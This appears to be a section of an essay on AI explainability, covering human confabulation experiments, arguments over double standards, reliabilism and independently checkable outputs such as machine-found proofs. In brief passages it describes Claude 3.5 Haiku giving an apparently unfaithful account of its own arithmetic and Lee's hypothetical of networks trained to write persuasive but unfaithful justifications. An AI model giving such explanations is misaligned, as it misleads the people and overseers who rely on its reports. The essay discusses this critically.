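*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

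In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Learning "ocean" and "moon", for example, was meant to make them more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the rate of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. The students could remember the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Some of them may have been right, since about half of the expected answers would have come up without the pairs.

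People can also attribute a reaction to something that didn't affect it. A scene from a John Updike novel moved students equally whether or not it included a description of a baby's messy crib. Yet 86% of those who read the description said it had added to the effect, and students who read the scene without it predicted that it would. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour much as an onlooker would, by picking a plausible cause, and are right when that cause happens to be the real one. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation about carrying the 1 seems to have a similar origin.

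In an older experiment, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Usually within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. When he asked how they had thought of this, fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord. That hint helped nobody, but all of them said it was what had helped.

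Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. The choices were also trivial, and people explained them only afterwards. Herbert Simon and Anders Ericsson later defended the reports people give while working on a problem. A doctor who reasons through a difficult case on paper probably gives a more accurate account of their thinking than a shopper who explains a choice of stockings afterwards.

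Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed that people sometimes give reasons for their choices that cannot be right. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand each person the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%, and no more than 26% by any measure. They explained the choices they had not made with as much confidence and detail as their real ones. Some cited features that only the face they had rejected had. A few described the face they had originally picked, for instance by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in their hand.

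This effect, called choice blindness, may be weaker than it looked. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computer versions of the experiment with 64 people and afterwards asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. The participants identified 135 of the 206 swaps (about 65%) that they had not clearly reported. Their pupils had also widened, a common sign of surprise, when they saw swaps they didn't report. But the identification rate was 83% for colour photographs of various subjects and only 29% for faces, and the people who saw faces also picked many unswapped pairs. The original result for faces may therefore largely hold.

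Some people who noticed a swap still gave false explanations. Ten participants in the colour-photograph experiment never reported a swap, and eight of them said they had made up reasons for choosing the picture on the screen, although they knew they had not chosen it.

### A few dozen steps

Simon won a Nobel prize for work that challenged economists' picture of people as perfect calculators. He argued that people cannot work out the best choice in most real situations because the calculation is too long, a limit he called bounded rationality. Edward Lee, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, builds on this idea in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality* (2022). A computer can easily take billions of steps to solve a problem, while people struggle with a few dozen. Lee infers that many human decisions come from fast, intuitive thinking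 rather than step-by-step reasoning. A deep network's outputs most resemble this intuitive thinking.

On this view, asking for the steps behind an intuitive decision encourages people to invent them. In *Do We Really Want Explainable AI?*, a recorded talk, Lee imagines a badly written law that lets a bank meet its duty to explain a loan decision by offering a multi-gigabyte file of arithmetic. A stricter law could be worse. Engineers would train one network to write a convincing argument of at most a dozen steps for any decision, and another to guess whether a person or a machine wrote it. As the networks improved by competing, the arguments would become so persuasive that hardly anyone could overturn a decision.

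The warning seems more urgent now that language models can write fluent reasons for almost anything. But it applies to a demand for convincing explanations, whereas the critics want faithful ones. In Lee's scheme, the second network would reward arguments for sounding human. To test faithfulness, one would change a fact the argument relies on, rerun the original decision, and check whether the result changed as the argument implied.

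Lee also goes too far in saying that no sequence of logical steps leads to a network's output. Later experiments on how a network names the capital of the state containing Dallas found at least part of such a sequence. People can follow roughly a few dozen steps in their heads, but with paper and enough time they can check proofs and company accounts that run to thousands of lines.

Lee's main human example is a study of Israeli judges, who granted about 65% of parole requests just after a meal break and almost none just before the next one. No judge would have given hunger as a reason. However, critics found that the cases were not heard in random order. Prisoners without lawyers, who succeeded less often, tended to come last before a break, so hunger may explain much less of the pattern than Lee suggests.

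### One standard or two

If human experts can't give the real steps, it may be unfair to insist that networks do. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to this as a double standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
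2. If they are, it is a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent.
3. Therefore the complaint is a mistake.

They criticized a 2018 report by a House of Lords committee, which called AI unacceptable in decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give "a full and satisfactory explanation". Under that rule, a hospital might have to wait years for a good diagnostic network while its doctors kept using hunches that nobody had examined.

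Zerilli and colleagues do not oppose a right to an explanation, but they want the explanation to be the kind people give each other. They borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that behaviour can be explained by physics, by how a thing is built, or by beliefs and aims. Mary's wish to save for a house explains why she stays in on Saturday, without any account of her neurons. Similarly, a judge explains a sentence by citing the facts and the law. Zerilli and colleagues would accept an explanation of a network's output that shows which inputs counted and how much, or what would have changed the result.

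The experiments give the first premise some support, but the second is doubtful even if the first is true. If a doctor and a program are equally bad at explaining a diagnosis, patients have reason to want better explanations from both, and more reason to press for them from whichever can more easily improve.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh make a similar reply. Everyone in the debate agrees that important decisions should be as transparent as possible if the drawbacks are small. Engineers can inspect and change a program's design far more easily than anyone can a brain's, and they are responsible for how they built it. It is therefore reasonable to expect more transparency from a program than from a person, at least until someone shows that the drawbacks are too great.

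Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX off Indonesia in 2018, which killed 189 people. Described in terms of beliefs and aims, the flight-control software "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That description leaves out what investigators most needed to know, that the software relied on a single sensor, which was faulty. The example is a good argument for looking inside a system, but people wrote that software and could read its design, while nobody wrote the corresponding rules in a deep network. A network's main advantage over a brain is that researchers can run it again on the same case, change one fact or switch off one part, and observe the effect, but they can't rerun a judge's morning without breakfast to see whether the ruling changes.

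Günther and Kasirzadeh also argue that some networks have no explanation in terms of beliefs. A network might recognise dogs by a quantity such as

$$x_1^7\cdot\frac{1}{x_2^3}\cdot x_4\cdot\sqrt[3]{x_5}$$

where each x is the colour value of a pixel, and nobody could turn this into a belief about dogs. That is possible, but they invented the formula. The 2026 studies of neurons suggest that most strong activations in the language models examined do have an understandable description.

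The reasons people give for a decision are also useful even if they are not its true causes. Suppose a parole board refuses a prisoner because of a fight in March. If the prisoner shows that someone else started it, the board has to find another reason or change its decision. If the board releases the next prisoner despite a similar fight, the first can complain of unequal treatment. A lawyer can question the board, and a court can overrule it if the reason is unlawful. The board could still hide its real motive behind a respectable reason, but it would have to keep acting as if that reason were the real one.

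A language model's stated reason does not bind it in this way. A user can question the model, but each reply comes from new runs of the network, and nothing ensures that its next decision will be consistent with its last explanation. The organisation using the model could agree to be bound by the stated reason instead. If that reason is the fight, the organisation could remove the fight from the record, run the model again and accept the new result. This would be a stricter test than most boards face and would not require a record of anyone's thinking.

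### Whether a good record is enough

In 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, asked people to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but can't explain how it works. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The AI would cure ten more patients out of every hundred, and it is hard to see what explanation those ten would accept in place of a cure.

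The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors already use treatments they can't fully explain, relying on evidence that they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing its mechanism, and they still don't fully understand why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. London also warned that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so preferring treatments that people can explain may lead to deaths. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign, so suppressing them with drugs made sense. But a large trial in the late 1980s found that patients who took either of two such drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

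In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a more general theory for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. They argue that people are justified in believing a simulation's result, even if nobody can follow the computation, if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces true results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against its equations and against measurements, from comparing different models, from the history of similar simulations, and from expert judgement.

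A trained network has less support of this kind. A weather simulation is supposed to solve known equations, so its programmers can check whether it does, but no known equations say which moles are cancerous. What remains is mostly accuracy on test cases. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, wrote that nobody had yet established any other grounds for considering a network reliable without appealing to its internal logic. That is not a fatal objection, since doctors also trusted aspirin because it had worked before. But such evidence is only good for cases like the ones already tested, and a test can easily miss a rare failure. If a system fails with probability p in each case, the chance that n test cases reveal no failure at all is

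$$(1-p)^n$$

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, a test on 1,000 patients has a 90% chance of missing it. A test needs about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If hospitals then used the system on ten million people, they could expect about 1,000 failures.

A change in conditions can do more damage. Using invented numbers, suppose that Hinton's AI surgeon cures only 10% of patients with some unusual anatomy, who made up 5% of those in the trial. It must have cured about 94% of the others to reach 90% overall. In a hospital where 30% of patients have that anatomy, its cure rate would be

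$$0.7\times 0.942+0.3\times 0.10\approx 0.69$$

The human surgeon, if equally good with both groups, would still cure 80%. Anyone who knew only the two averages would choose the wrong surgeon for that hospital. A medicine's overall record can mislead in the same way. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, but its makers sold it to pregnant women without testing its effects on unborn children, and more than 10,000 babies were born with malformations.

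Pomerleau's van is the clearest case where an explanation was useful in a way that a driving record could not be. More miles on the same grassy highway would only have improved the van's record, but someone who knew the one-sentence explanation, that it steered by the grass, could have predicted trouble on a bridge without driving onto one. A tester might have thought of bridges anyway, but the explanation narrowed down what to test.

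Explanations can miss rare failures too. If a fault depends on a part of the network that rarely matters, explanations of a thousand ordinary outputs may never reveal it. The reliabilists are right that explanations can't replace testing. Their case is strongest where conditions are stable and people soon find out whether the system was right. Aspirin stays the same chemical from year to year, but a company may replace its model every few months, and people then have to establish the new version's reliability again.

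### Outputs that people can check for themselves

Some answers can be checked without trusting either the network or its record. If a network answers that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, even if the network guessed.

Philosophers distinguish the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. A network's opacity does no harm in discovery if the justification doesn't depend on the network. Duede argues that much of the science done with deep networks works this way.

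The main example is a 2021 project on knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic number called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, when guessing would have managed 25%. This suggested that a connection existed. They then found that three of the measurements accounted for most of the network's success, and combined these into a new quantity, the slope. Their first conjecture about it turned out to have exceptions, so they revised it and proved that, for every knot K of a broad class called hyperbolic knots,

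$$|2\sigma(K)-\text{slope}(K)|\le c\,\text{vol}(K)\,\text{inj}(K)^{-3}$$

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj measures how narrow that space gets. The right-hand side limits how far twice the signature can be from the slope. The proof doesn't mention the network, so a mathematician could check every line without knowing the network existed. Finding the idea did depend on knowing which inputs mattered, so the project used a little explanation at that stage.

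Duede does not extend this defence to outputs that scientists treat as findings in themselves, and gives predicted protein structures as an example. Laboratories can check a predicted structure by experiment, but the predictions are valuable largely because they save scientists from doing that for every protein.

An AI system can now also supply the justification. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports on six papers, dated 4 December 2026, in which an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture said that no space matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the papers construct spaces that do. GeekRadar also reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks that every step follows from definitions and earlier steps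 by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the conjecture as mathematicians understand it, but after that they don't need to judge whether the model is reliable.

The proof is a sequential logic for the theorem, since each step follows by a stated rule and a patient specialist could read them all. But it doesn't explain the model's output in the same way, because it doesn't record which ideas the model tried first or what in its weights led it to this construction. Another model could have reached the same proof by a different route. The theorem is true however the proof was found, though a mathematician hoping to solve the next problem might very much want to know how the model found it.

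Human mathematicians can't always explain how they reached a result either. Nisbett and Wilson quote Henri Poincaré as saying that one of his discoveries came to him without anything in his earlier thoughts seeming to have prepared him for it. Nobody rejected the result for lack of such an explanation, because he could prove it.

Other outputs allow only a partial check. Programmers can test code a model has written, but the tests cover only the situations somebody thought of. How easily doctors can check a diagnosis depends on the disease and on the answer. If a network labels a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can show within days whether it is right. If it labels the mole harmless, the patient will probably go home without a biopsy, and any mistake may go unnoticed until the cancer has spread. Most psychiatric diagnoses have no laboratory test to confirm them. In an emergency, doctors may have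 to treat the patient before any test comes back, and the treatment can then hide whether the diagnosis was right, as it did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

Risk ratings used in parole decisions are even harder to check. If a board keeps someone in prison because a program rates them as dangerous, nobody can see what that person would have done outside. Releasing them gives only a weak check, because someone with a 20% risk of reoffending will most likely not reoffend, and if they do, the estimate may still have been correct. Researchers can compare predictions with results for thousands of released prisoners, but boards considered those people safe enough to release, so the comparison is least informative about the prisoners who stayed inside. A prisoner who wants to challenge a rating therefore has to dispute the facts and reasons behind it, and first has to find out what they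 were.
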